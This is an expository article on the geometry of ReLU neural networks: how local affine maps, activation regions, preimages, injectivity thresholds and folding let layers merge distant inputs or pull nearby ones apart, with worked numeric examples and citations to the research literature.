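# How neural network layers bring distant inputs together and move nearby inputs apart

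## Layers that apply a different affine map in each region

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer and produces a new list. The distance between two inputs can therefore be measured before the first layer and again after each one. This distance changes as the inputs pass through the network, and for many tasks it has to. An image classifier should give the same label to two photographs of cats that have almost no pixel values in common, and it may have to give different labels to two pictures that differ only in a small detail.

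A typical layer first multiplies its input vector z by a weight matrix W and adds a constant bias vector b. A map of this form, Wz + b, is called *affine*. The layer then applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to each of the resulting numbers separately. The most familiar activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(u) = max(u, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *A Spline Theory of Deep Networks* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018) defines a layer as one nonlinear operation together with any affine operations between it and the previous nonlinear one, so any network splits into layers in only one way. Each number a layer outputs is the activation of one *unit*, or neuron, and the vector of these activations is the layer's *representation* of the input.

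Without the nonlinear step, a layer would be an affine map, which turns the difference x − y into W(x − y) wherever x and y lie. The distance between two outputs would therefore depend only on the difference between the inputs. Stacking such layers would not change this because, as Balestriero and Baraniuk note, a composition of affine maps is itself an affine map.

With a nonlinearity, even a small network can bring distant inputs together and move nearby inputs apart. Suppose the input is a single number x, and the first layer has two units, which compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The second layer has one unit, which adds these values to get |x| and outputs ReLU(20|x| − 20). This network maps −3 and 3, which are 6 apart, to the same output, 40, and maps 1.0 and 1.1, which are only 0.1 apart, to 0 and 2.

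### One matrix and one constant per region

For a given input, every ReLU unit is either on, with a positive output, or off, with an output of zero. The input's *activation pattern* lists these states as ones and zeros. In the small network, the input 3 has the pattern 1, 0, 1 (two units in the first layer, one in the second), and −3 has the pattern 0, 1, 1.

Once the pattern is fixed, the ReLUs become ordinary matrix multiplications. Avant and Morgansen (2020), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions*, write ReLU as a diagonal matrix with a one for each unit that is on and a zero for each unit that is off. Call this matrix D₁ for the first layer, D₂ for the second, and so on. The first layer computes D₁(W₁x + b₁), the second computes D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂), and n layers together compute Ax + c, where

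A = DₙWₙ ⋯ D₂W₂D₁W₁.

The constant c is the sum of the biases, each multiplied by the matrices that come after it. For two layers it is D₂W₂D₁b₁ + D₂b₂; *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) gives the formula for any depth. The matrix A and the constant c make up the *local affine map*, which is local because the on/off matrices depend on the input.

In the example, the inputs 3 and −3 reach the same output through affine maps with opposite slopes. W₁ is the column (1, −1), W₂ is the row (20, 20), b₁ is zero and b₂ is −20. For the input 3, the matrix D₁ keeps only the unit with weight 1, so A = 20 and the output is 20 × 3 − 20 = 40. For −3, it keeps only the unit with weight −1, so A = −20 and the output is (−20) × (−3) − 20 = 40.

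| Inputs | Activation pattern | A | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| x < −1 | 0, 1, 1 | −20 | −20 |
| −1 ≤ x < 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 < x ≤ 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x > 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 20 | −20 |

Each row of the table is a *region*, the set of all inputs that share one activation pattern up to a given layer. Regions are convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two points of a region stays inside it. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) explain why in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. When the states of all units in the earlier layers are fixed, the next unit's value before its ReLU is an affine function of the input, so the inputs that turn the unit on lie on one side of a flat boundary. A region is therefore an intersection of half-spaces, one for each hidden unit up to that layer, and such an intersection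 is convex. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves the same for any continuous piecewise-linear activation function.

At the boundary between two regions, both local maps give the same value. For example, at the input 1.0 the second-layer unit receives exactly zero and counts as off, but the neighboring region's map also gives 20 × 1 − 20 = 0. The function is therefore continuous, and a boundary point can be assigned to either region.

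Other authors use the terms "polytope" and "linear region", but not always with the same meaning. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions in use that can give different counts for the same network. Some are based on activation patterns, and others only on the function that the network computes. The small network has five regions by activation pattern, or four if the single point x = 0 is excluded. It has three by any definition based only on the function, since the output is zero from −1 to 1. Activation patterns preserve more information, because two inputs can go through the same overall affine map while activating different units. Stargalla and colleagues also proved that counting regions exactly is intractable in general under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer, so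 nobody can write out a table like the one above for a network of realistic size.

Many networks fit this description. Hein and colleagues list fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, skip connections, and average and max pooling, as long as the activation function is piecewise affine. Leaky ReLU qualifies. It multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead of setting them to zero, so its diagonal matrices hold that slope where those of ReLU hold a zero. Sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent do not qualify, because they are curved. The literature mostly uses the term "piecewise linear", but *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) points out that the pieces have constant terms and are therefore affine.

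### Convergence and separation

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea of describing a network by which inputs it brings together and which it moves apart. The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what a trained network has learned in terms of its internal parts. Researchers in this field usually base their explanations on single neurons or on directions in the space of activations. Black and colleagues proposed using regions instead, which they call polytopes, and identifying each region by its activation pattern, which they call its "spline code".

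Near the end of the paper, they suggest following the "representational flow" between regions. A network performs *representational convergence* when it takes inputs that are far apart, such as two pictures of cats, and brings them close together in a later layer's space. It performs *representational divergence* when it moves apart inputs that are close together but have different meanings at a later layer. They write that convergence needs different regions to have affine maps that send their inputs to similar places, and divergence needs maps that send nearby regions to distant ones. They describe this as a "potentially important idea" and drew a diagram of it, but did not measure it. Their experiments tested other predictions, mainly about where region boundaries lie.

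Distance alone gives a cleaner definition than their account, which also relies on meaning, because meaning is hard to define inside a network. For any two distinct inputs to a layer, the relevant ratio is the distance between their representations after the layer divided by the distance before it. The inputs converge at that layer if the ratio is below one and separate if it is above one. Convergence is exact when the ratio is zero. Separation in this sense is unrelated to linear separability, the property that a flat boundary can divide two classes. The ratio over several layers is the product of the ratios at each layer.

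The first layer maps −3 and 3 to (0, 3) and (3, 0). The inputs are 6 apart and these points are about 4.24 apart, so the ratio is 0.71, a mild convergence. The layer bends the input line into a right angle without merging any two points, so this fold is one-to-one. The second layer maps both points to 40, for a ratio of zero. The combined fold is many-to-one, with whole regions sharing their outputs, and no later layer can give the two inputs different representations. For 1.0 and 1.1, the first layer has a ratio of exactly 1, and the second layer produces all the separation, with a ratio of 20.

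When inputs from different regions map to exactly the same point, you also can't tell from that point which region an input came from. In the first layer, a unit is on exactly when its entry in the representation is positive, so you can read the activation pattern from the representation. From the second layer on, the representation doesn't always determine which units were on in earlier layers, as *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* explains. The output 40, for example, could have come from 3 or −3, so the sign of the input is lost even if it matters for the task.

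A serious weakness of raw ratios is that they depend on the units of a layer's output. Changing the 20 in the second layer to 0.2 makes it compute ReLU(0.2(|x| − 1)). The inputs 1.0 and 1.1 now map to 0 and 0.02, so the ratio falls from 20 to 0.2 and separation becomes convergence. But every output has only been divided by 100, and a further layer could multiply by 100 to restore the original values exactly. Convergence and separation therefore have to be defined relative to a stated scale.

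One could use the distance between the inputs 0 and 3 as a reference. It grows from 3 to 40, a factor of 13.3. Relative to that growth, the inputs 1.0 and 1.1 move apart by a factor of 1.5, whether the weight is 20 or 0.2. Using a reference can also change whether a pair counts as converging or moving apart. The inputs 0.9 and 1.1 end at 0 and 2, so their distance grows tenfold, but relative to the reference it changes by a factor of 0.75, which counts as converging. With real data, the typical distance between many inputs at the same layer is a better reference than the distance between a single pair. Only exact convergence needs no reference, because rescaling doesn't change a distance of zero.

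### Adding up the matrices along a segment

An exact formula connects these distances to the local affine maps. Let f be the function from the input to some layer, and let x and y be two inputs. Region boundaries divide the straight segment from y to x into pieces. Regions are convex, so the segment crosses each of them at most once, and the number of pieces is finite. Let λₖ be the share of the segment that lies in region k, and let Aₖ be that region's matrix. The shares add up to 1.

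Going along the kth piece changes the input by λₖ(x − y). The layer's representation changes by Aₖ times that, because the region's constant is the same at both ends of the piece and drops out. Where two pieces meet, the two local maps agree, so there are no jumps to account for. Adding up the changes gives

f(x) − f(y) = (λ₁A₁ + λ₂A₂ + ⋯ + λₘAₘ)(x − y).

The difference between two representations is thus the difference between the inputs, multiplied by a weighted average of the matrices met on the way. Avant and Morgansen derive this for a single ReLU layer. The argument uses only continuity and a finite number of affine pieces, so it holds just as well for a stack of layers. (With a smooth activation function, the average becomes an integral of the matrix of derivatives along the segment.)

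A third of the segment from −3 to 3 lies in the region with A = −20, a third in the two flat regions with A = 0, and a third in the region with A = 20. The average slope is therefore zero, so −3 and 3 have the same output. The segment from 1.0 to 1.1 lies in the region with A = 20, apart from the endpoint 1.0, so the outputs of its endpoints differ by 20 × 0.1 = 2. The inputs −2.9 and 3 move closer together without merging, with outputs of 38 and 40. The slope is 20 over 2/5.9 of the segment between them and −20 over 1.9/5.9 of it, so the average slope is about 0.34. Multiplying this by the distance of 5.9 gives the output difference of 2.

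So distant inputs can converge even when none of the matrices between them shrinks anything. In the example, both outer regions stretch distances twentyfold. The averaged matrix only has to shrink the particular difference x − y, and large matrices with opposite effects can average out to almost nothing.

A single ReLU layer cannot produce this kind of cancellation. Its local matrices differ only in which rows of W are switched on, so averaging them multiplies each row by the share of the segment on which that unit is on. This share is between 0 and 1, so averaging can shrink a row but cannot make positive and negative copies of it cancel. Each first-layer unit is on for half of the segment from −3 to 3, so the averaged matrix is the column (½, −½). Multiplying it by the segment's length, 6, gives (3, −3), which is the difference between the layer's outputs at the two endpoints, (3, 0) −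 (0, 3). The cancellation happens in the next layer, whose weights add the two entries to give zero.

Separation is more constrained, because an average of matrices cannot stretch a difference more than the strongest of them does. Two nearby inputs can move far apart only if some region on the segment between them has a matrix that stretches strongly in their direction. This qualifies the idea that the maps carry nearby regions to distant ones. The function is continuous, so neighbouring regions must also meet in the output. The gap between the outputs for 1.0 and 1.1 opens up inside one region. Black and colleagues expect neighbouring regions to have similar maps if no unit has unusually large weights, since only one unit changes state at a typical boundary. The weight of 20 is an exception, because a single unit turns on as x passes 1 and the slope goes from 0 to 20.

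A slightly different measurement can miss the cancellation. The experiments in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length* (2021) also cut a segment at region boundaries and apply each region's matrix, but they add up the lengths of the resulting pieces. As the input goes from −3 to 3, the output of the small network falls from 40 to 0 and climbs back to 40. The output path has length 80, more than thirteen times the length of the input segment, even though its endpoints coincide. Bounds on a network's sensitivity can miss the cancellation too. Avant and Morgansen look for an upper limit on the ratio of output distance to input distance, the Lipschitz constant, and one of their bounds averages the norms of the local matrices instead of the matrices themselves. A matrix's norm is the most it can stretch any vector. Norms are never negative, so they cannot cancel. Applied to the whole stack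 for −3 and 3, that average is 13.3, while the actual ratio is zero.

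## How distant inputs come to share a representation

A single ReLU layer gives two inputs x and y the same representation only if both lie in the same region, because the units that are on are exactly those with positive outputs. The region's matrix DW must also send the difference x − y to zero. This happens if W sends the difference to zero, or if W(x − y) is nonzero only in entries that D zeroes. Inputs from different regions can merge only when the next layer's matrix is applied.

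### Units that are off

In *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018) worked out which inputs produce a given output of a ReLU layer, a set called the output's *preimage*. Each unit that is on contributes an equation, because its weighted input plus its bias must equal the observed positive output. Each unit that is off contributes only an inequality, because its value before the ReLU can be anything from zero down.

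Suppose the layer has n inputs and the rows that are on have rank r. The equations then fix r directions of the input space and leave n − r free. If r = n, only one input produces the output. If r is smaller, you can move the input along a free direction without changing any unit that is on, and the output stays the same until another unit turns on. The preimage is bounded exactly when this eventually happens in every free direction.

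A small layer that Haider, Ehler and Balazs (2024), in *Injectivity of ReLU layers*, use as an example makes this concrete. It has two inputs, no biases and three units, whose weight vectors have length one and point 120 degrees apart:

ReLU(x₂), ReLU(−0.87x₁ − 0.5x₂), ReLU(0.87x₁ − 0.5x₂).

| Units in the layer | Output | Inputs that produce it |
|---|---|---|
| all three | 1, 0, 0.37 | the point (1, 1) |
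| all three | 0.87, 0, 0 | the segment from (−0.5, 0.87) to (0.5, 0.87) |
| the first two | 0.87, 0 | everything to the right of (−0.5, 0.87) at the same height |

In the middle row only the first unit is on, so x₂ has to be 0.87, but x₁ can vary between −0.5, where the second unit turns on, and 0.5, where the third does. Without the third unit, x₁ could increase without limit, and inputs arbitrarily far apart would have the same output.

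The preimage is bounded exactly when moving far enough in any free direction would turn on some unit that was off. This requires more off units than free directions. Inequalities alone can narrow the preimage to a single point. For example, only the zero input produces the output (0, 0, 0) in the three-unit layer. This happens only when more unit boundaries pass through one point than there are free directions, which Behrmann and colleagues consider very unlikely unless someone designs the layer for it.

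Their algorithm for classifying a preimage first computes the rank of the on rows. If the rank equals n, the preimage is a single point and the algorithm stops. Otherwise it finds a basis for the free directions and expresses the off rows in that basis. If the off rows don't outnumber the free directions, the preimage is unbounded. If they do, a linear program searches for positive weights that make the off rows sum to zero. When such weights exist, the off rows point to all sides and the preimage is bounded.

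Behrmann and colleagues ran this analysis on the first layer of a network they had trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images with 784 pixels each. They gave the layer 3,500 units so that roughly 784 were likely to be active. They treated test images with 784 or more active units as having single-point preimages. Between 723 and 784 active units, some preimages were bounded and others unbounded, and below 723 all were unbounded. Any change to the image within a bounded preimage was imperceptible, because the equations already fixed the image so closely.

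Much larger changes were possible in a second network, with only 100 units in its first layer. The researchers picked a "3" from the test images that switched on the fewest of these units. They then used a linear program to find the image most like a chosen "6" or "4" that had the same 100 first-layer outputs as the 3 and pixel values between 0 and 1. The resulting images resembled a 6 and a 4, yet no later layer could distinguish them from the 3. The ReLU is only part of the cause, because a matrix with 100 rows lets the input change along at least 684 of its 784 directions without affecting the output, even when every unit is on.

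When a layer has as many units as input dimensions, the ReLU can be the only step that gives different inputs the same output. *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers* (Vallin, Larsson and Larson, 2023) describes such a layer, with d input dimensions, d units and an invertible weight matrix. The boundaries of the d units meet at one point and divide the input space into 2ᵈ regions. Any input can be written as that point plus a combination of d direction vectors, chosen so that each coefficient is the value of one unit before the ReLU. The ReLU replaces the negative coefficients with zero, so the layer projects every input onto the cone where all units are on and then applies an affine map. A region with k active units is flattened to k dimensions, so only the cone keeps all d dimensions, which is one region out of 1,024 in a layer with ten units.

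### Directions that the matrix deletes or shrinks

Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it maps to perpendicular output directions, scaling each by a fixed factor called a *singular value*. Two inputs that differ only along a direction with factor zero map to the same output. If the factor is between zero and one, they move closer together but remain distinct. A matrix with fewer rows than columns always has at least one direction with factor zero.

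To see how these factors develop with depth, Behrmann and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images. They computed the singular values of the local matrix A after each layer at 50 test images and took medians. Over the first five convolutional layers of the wider network, the largest singular value grew and the small ones fell considerably. A difference along a weak direction therefore shrinks in absolute terms, and even more relative to the growing scale of the layer. The sixth layer reduced the resolution of the image, and this step together with the inactive units removed weak directions entirely, leaving far fewer nonzero singular values with a smaller spread among them.

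The ReLU could also create weak directions by removing rows. Suppose one row is nearly perpendicular to all the others. If its unit turns off, moving the input in that row's direction barely changes the layer's output. Behrmann and colleagues proved an upper limit on the smallest nonzero singular value in this situation, but the limit was uninformative in the layer they checked in the wider network. There, 5,120 rows were still on, many of them correlated with the removed ones, and the limit was about 6, while even the largest singular value was below 2.5. In two layers where they compared singular values just before and just after the ReLU, the values fell only slightly. The ReLU's effect was stronger in the second layer of a narrower network, which had fewer spare rows. So the shrinkage in the wide network seems to come mostly from multiplying weight matrices.

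All these singular values apply to the region around one test image. For two photographs far apart, the relevant matrix is the average along the segment between them, where opposite effects can cancel.

### Regions whose images overlap

That cancellation makes a many-to-one fold possible. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) shows how to build such folds on a large scale, and compares a layer's mapping to the folding of a sheet of paper. For example, the map from (x₁, x₂) to (|x₁|, |x₂|) folds the plane once along each axis and lays all four quadrants on top of each other.

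The construction for a single input x uses p units. The first computes ReLU(x), the second ReLU(2(x − 1)), the third ReLU(2(x − 2)), and so on. (These weights come from the paper's proof. The formulas in the main text have shifts half as large, which produces the same pattern at half the size.) The construction then combines the units with alternating signs, taking the first minus the second plus the third, and so on. Between 0 and 1 this sum rises with slope 1. At x = 1 the second unit turns on and changes the slope by −2, so the sum falls back to zero at x = 2, where the third unit turns on and makes it rise again. The resulting zigzag maps each of the p intervals (0, 1), (1, 2), …, (p − 1, p) onto the same interval (0, 1).

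A ReLU layer outputs its units separately, so it cannot form this sum, but the next layer's weight matrix can. With two units, the inputs 0.8 and 1.2 have the representations (0.8, 0) and (1.2, 0.4), and subtracting the second entry from the first gives 0.8 in both cases. The ReLU layer bends the input line, and the matrix then removes the direction in which these two representations differ. The network that computed |x| merged −3 and 3 in the same way.

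Depth multiplies the number of merged copies. The folded line covers the interval from 0 to 1. Doubling it makes it cover 0 to 2, and a second pair of units can fold it again:

| Input | After one fold | After two folds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Four intervals now share the same outputs, and a third fold would make it eight. With n₀ inputs and p units per input in each layer, a layer folds each coordinate independently, so it maps p^(n₀) cubes onto one.

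For a network with two inputs and six units per layer, p is 3 and each layer merges 9 squares. After three layers, 729 squares of the input plane share a single set of outputs, so the network repeats a fourth layer's behavior on this set in all 729 squares. Six units in general position divide a plane into 1 + 6 + 15 = 22 regions, so the network can have at least 729 × 22 = 16,038 regions. A network with all 24 units in one layer can have at most 301. Montúfar and colleagues proved the general form of this lower bound to explain why depth makes networks more expressive.

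The bound describes what suitable weights can achieve and gives little information about what training produces. Montúfar and colleagues looked for folding in a trained network. They took two training examples that activated a hidden unit to a similar degree and altered one until the activations were exactly equal. This doesn't show that the two inputs share a representation, because many unrelated inputs will produce the same activation in a single unit. To share a representation, they must match in every unit of the layer.

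They also argue that their region counts do not depend on finely tuned weights, because regions have positive volume and survive small changes to the weights. Exact merging is less robust. The construction is a special case because all units in a layer take the same n₀ alternating sums as input, so even a layer with many units receives only n₀ different numbers. In *Globally Injective ReLU Networks*, Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues (2021) studied two stacks of layers joined by a random matrix, where each stack gives different outputs to different inputs. They proved that if the network has n inputs and the matrix outputs at least 2n + 1 numbers, the combined network merges no inputs, with probability one. The randomness can be an arbitrarily small change to a fixed matrix. The result holds because the representations form an n-dimensional sheet, and a sheet placed at random in so many dimensions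 almost never passes through itself. Folds in wide layers can therefore be expected to bring copies close together more often than they make them coincide, unless inactive units complete the merging.

### When a layer merges nothing

A function is *injective* if it gives different outputs to different inputs. In a ReLU layer, an input shares its output with no other input if the weight matrix rows that give positive values for it have rank n, the input dimension. It is hard to guarantee that this condition holds for every input.

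*The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer* (Xie, preprint, October 2026) studies a layer with n inputs, no biases, and independent, normally distributed weights. The layer is injective exactly when every input direction activates at least n units. Counting active units is enough because any n rows of the weight matrix are linearly independent with probability one. Only the input's direction matters because, without biases, multiplying an input by a positive number doesn't change which units are active. If some direction activates fewer than n units, an input along it can move slightly in a direction orthogonal to all the active units' weights without changing the output. Otherwise, two inputs with equal outputs give at least n independent equations for their difference, which must therefore be zero.

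The criterion implies that the layer needs at least 2n units. A unit that is on for x is off for −x, so these two directions need n units each and can't share any. A paired layer achieves this minimum by computing ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) for every coordinate, and subtracting the second from the first recovers x. Puthawala and colleagues proved that every injective zero-bias layer with exactly 2n units has this form, up to a change of basis and positive scaling of the units. They also built an image generator with paired filters and found that its image quality was comparable to the ordinary version's.

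Random layers have to be wider. At any one input, each unit is on with probability ½, so 2n random units give about n active ones. But injectivity depends on the worst direction, which can be chosen after the weights are known. Even 4n units are at best borderline, by a short argument in the preprint. Some direction almost certainly turns off all of the first 2n units, or slightly fewer. The weights of the remaining 2n or so units are independent of that direction, so about half of them are on, leaving only about n active in total.

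Xie proves that there is a sharp threshold in the number of units per input. As n grows with this number fixed, the probability that the layer is injective tends to zero below the threshold and to one above it. What happens exactly at the threshold is still unknown. Puthawala and colleagues had already shown that 3.3 units per input are too few and 10.5 are enough, and Xie narrows the range to at least 4 and less than 7. A formula from statistical physics determines the exact value, and Maillard and colleagues had earlier used it to predict a threshold near 6.698. Xie proves that the formula is correct but not that its value is 6.698. That figure comes from increasingly detailed numerical trials, which gave 7.648, 6.716, 6.700 and finally 6.698. Each trial only estimates an upper bound, so the rigorous lower bound is still 4.

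The threshold is for random layers that keep all possible inputs distinct, but a network only has to distinguish the inputs it receives. In an experiment by Puthawala and colleagues, a random layer with 2.1 units per pixel, far below the threshold, still switched on enough units to uniquely determine an MNIST digit. It did not switch on enough for an artificial image made by averaging the weight vectors and reversing the sign, or for some blends of this image with real digits. Training can make inputs harder to distinguish. The first layer that Behrmann and colleagues trained on MNIST had about 4.5 units per pixel, so 784 active units, one per pixel, would be only 22% of the layer. A random zero-bias layer has half its units active on average.

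Puthawala and colleagues show that a layer with biases is injective if the units with non-negative biases satisfy the zero-bias criterion by themselves. Their lemma also includes the converse, which is false. The units ReLU(x + 1) and ReLU(−x − 1) together determine x, but only the first has a non-negative bias, and it is off for every x below −1. Applying this pair to each coordinate gives a counterexample for any number of inputs. Haider and colleagues proved that the minimum of 2n units holds for all biases as long as the inputs can be arbitrarily large. Far enough from the origin, the biases no longer affect which units are on.

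This minimum no longer applies when the inputs come from a bounded set, which is the main reason Haider and colleagues treat the weights, biases and domain together. They use frame theory, the study of how well a redundant set of vectors represents a space. With zero biases, their three-unit layer merges (0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, 0.87), two points on the unit circle that are one unit apart. Adding a bias of 0.5 to each unit changes their outputs to (1.37, 0, 0.5) and (1.37, 0.5, 0). With these biases, at least two units are on at every point of the disc, except in boundary cases that cause no merging, so three units are enough to distinguish all points of the disc, whereas the whole plane would require four.

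With larger biases, n units are enough to avoid merging inputs within a ball. If the weight vectors have length one and are linearly independent, a bias of r keeps every unit on throughout the ball of radius r. The layer is an injective affine map there, so it neither merges nor folds inputs. For given weights and biases, Haider and colleagues describe the largest set on which enough units are on, which is the set of all inputs at which some n units with linearly independent weight vectors are on together. For a given domain, they also approximate numerically how far the biases can be lowered before merging begins. This makes it possible to check whether a trained layer merges inputs within the range of its data, which can't be determined from the Gaussian threshold.

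### What later layers can undo

Once a layer maps two inputs to the same vector, no later layer can separate them, regardless of its width or training, because it receives the same vector for both. Adding an injective layer after a non-injective one therefore cannot make the network injective, which is why Behrmann and colleagues analyse one layer at a time.

A network can be injective even if a later layer merges some of its possible inputs, because that layer may never receive them. Puthawala and colleagues give the example of an injective ReLU layer followed by a second layer that only applies another ReLU. The second layer would merge all negative numbers, but the first layer outputs none, so the second changes nothing and the network is injective.

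If two inputs have moved close together without merging, a later layer can move them apart again by amplifying the remaining difference. The more the earlier layer shrank the difference, the more amplification this takes. For an injective layer without biases, Puthawala and colleagues proved that the ratio of output distance to input distance can't fall below a positive constant. This constant is the smallest singular value of the active rows in any region, divided by the square root of twice the number of units. It can be much lower than the smallest ratio the layer produces. For the paired layer with 100 inputs, the constant is 0.05, but the ratio never falls below 0.71.

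Amplifying a difference also amplifies any error in the same direction. Leaky ReLU illustrates the problem. The function is injective, so a layer that uses it merges nothing as long as the layer's matrix deletes no direction. With a slope of 0.01 for negative values, a unit maps −3 and −1 to −0.03 and −0.01, where ReLU would map both to zero. A later layer can multiply by 100 to restore the original distance, but an error of 0.01 in one of the outputs would then become an error of 1. Behrmann and colleagues describe this as swapping invariance for an unstable inverse.

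Leaky units also don't prevent folds. The sum of a leaky unit applied to x and another applied to −x is 0.99|x|, so the matrix that adds them merges −3 and 3 exactly, as it would with ordinary ReLUs. To rule out exact merging, the matrices must also preserve every difference. Behrmann and colleagues mention one such network, i-RevNet, which is invertible up to its last layer and was trained successfully on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its inverse is strongly unstable because the network shrinks many directions of the input to almost nothing.

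## How nearby inputs are moved apart

The ReLU itself never moves two inputs apart. Let u and v be one unit's values for two inputs before the ReLU. If both are positive, their difference stays the same, and if both are negative, it becomes zero. If u is positive and v is negative, the difference falls from u − v to u. In every case,

ReLU(u) − ReLU(v) = s(u − v), with s between 0 and 1.

The factor s is the fraction of the segment between the two inputs where the unit is on. ReLU can't increase the magnitude of any entry of the difference between two vectors, so it can't increase the distance between them either. For example, it turns the vectors (3, −1) and (1, 2) into (3, 0) and (1, 2), which reduces the distance between them from 3.61 to 2.83. The same holds for leaky ReLU, except that s can't fall below its slope for negative inputs.

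Any growth in distance must therefore come from the weights. The ReLU can still move two inputs apart relative to the average distance by shrinking the distances between other pairs. For example, if we apply a ReLU to each whole number from −4 to 4, five of the nine results are zero. The average distance between pairs falls from 3.33 to 1.67, but 3 and 4 stay one apart, so their distance doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 of the average.

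### How far the weights can stretch a difference

A single layer can multiply the distance between two inputs by at most the largest singular value of its weight matrix. A stack of layers multiplies the difference between the inputs by the average of the local matrices along the segment joining them, so it can multiply the distance by at most the largest singular value of any local matrix along that segment. That value is at most the product of the weight matrices' largest singular values, because the on/off matrices between them only keep entries or set them to zero.

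Modest factors compound quickly over many layers:

| Factor per layer | After 10 layers | After 50 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 1.05 | 1.6 | 11 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 117 |
| 1.2 | 6.2 | 9,100 |

A network reaches these totals only if every layer stretches the same difference. Suppose one layer multiplies the first entry of its input by 3 and divides the second by 3, and the next layer does the reverse. Each matrix has a largest singular value of 3, so the product of these values allows a ninefold stretch. But if all units are on, the two layers together return the input unchanged. The product can therefore be much larger than the actual stretch, and the singular values of the local matrix A are more informative.

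Growth that all distances share doesn't separate any pair relative to the typical distance. For that, the layers have to stretch the pair's difference more than they stretch most differences. The wider convolutional network that Behrmann and colleagues examined had this imbalance over its first layers. (The next section covers how distances behave on average when the weights are random.)

### What changes at a region boundary

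Because the network is continuous, two nearby inputs can't jump apart at a region boundary, but the rate and direction of change can differ on its two sides. Suppose that an earlier unit switches on at the boundary w·x + b = 0, where w·x + b is that unit's value before its ReLU. Let g₁ and g₂ be the affine functions that give a later unit's value, also before its ReLU, on the off side and the on side. Huang (2026), in *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks*, shows that

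g₂(x) = g₁(x) + λ(w·x + b).

The number λ is the total weight with which the earlier unit's output reaches the later unit, through all the units that are on. The bracket is zero at the boundary, so the two functions agree there, and their difference grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary.

The slope, however, changes abruptly, by λw. Because w is perpendicular to the boundary, only movement across the boundary has a different effect on each side. A layer has many units, each with its own λ, so as an input crosses the boundary, its representation can change direction as well as speed. In the small network from the first section, where the slope goes from 0 to 20 at x = 1, the inputs 0.99 and 1.01 map to 0 and 0.2. The distance between them grows by a factor of 10, which is the average of the two slopes.

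A classifier can give different labels to two inputs that produce almost the same outputs, because its last step only picks the largest output. This matters for adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to change the label.

Huang also shows that a later unit's boundary can turn where it crosses an earlier unit's boundary. It remains connected there because g₁ and g₂ agree where the earlier unit switches. A first-layer unit's boundary is always flat, but a later unit can have a bent boundary or several disconnected ones. For example, the second-layer unit of the small network switches at both −1 and 1. Unlike a flat boundary, a bent one can enclose a group of inputs.

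### Distance and linear separability

Many tasks only require a representation in which a flat boundary separates the classes, even if the classes are close together. A straight line can separate two parallel strips that are a thousandth of a unit apart, but no straight line can separate a disc of radius 1 from a ring of radius 100 around it, although they are 99 units apart. Multiplying all coordinates by ten makes these distances ten times larger but doesn't change whether a straight line can separate the classes.

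An affine map can't create linear separability. Suppose v·z + c is positive for one class and negative for the other after the map z = Wx + b. Substituting for z gives an affine function of x with the same signs, so a flat boundary already divided the classes before the map. However, a map that deletes a direction can destroy separability. For example, the points (0, 1) and (0, −1) are linearly separable, but keeping only their first coordinate merges them. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) states a theorem that no linear map changes the degree of linear separability, which is too broad because it includes such maps.

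A ReLU layer can make two classes linearly separable, even when the inputs are one-dimensional. Suppose one class contains the numbers from −0.5 to 0.5 and the other contains those from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2. No single threshold separates them. The small network's first layer, with units ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), bends the number line into a right angle, with the inner class around the corner and the outer class farther out along both arms. The line where the two outputs add up to 0.75 then separates the classes. The layer achieves this without increasing any distances, since inputs with the same sign stay equally far apart and inputs with opposite signs move closer together.

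### A crease into an unused dimension

Keup and Helias (2022), in *Origami in N dimensions*, argue that fully connected networks create most of their linear separability in this way. They compare a layer to a forge, where the affine map positions the data on the anvil and each ReLU strikes it from one side. Each ReLU moves all points on the off side of its boundary onto the boundary. If the data already fill every dimension of the layer, this presses points together and only deforms the data from the outside. To reach a point in the interior, a ReLU has to flatten everything farther out in the same direction, so a class that lies inside another is hard to expose.

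A layer with more units than the data have dimensions can bend the data without merging any points. In the example, the affine map sends x to (x, −x), a diagonal line in the plane. The ReLU then sets each point's negative entry to 0, which gives (x, 0) for positive x and (0, −x) for negative x. No points merge, but the line now bends at the origin, so the middle of the data is at an exposed corner.

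The angle between the unit's coordinate axis and the data, 45 degrees in the example, determines whether this works. Any angle strictly between 0 and 90 degrees produces a crease. At 0 degrees, the ReLU moves points along the data and merges them, just as a single unit ReLU(x) maps all negative numbers to 0. At 90 degrees, the unit has the same value for every input, so there is no crease.

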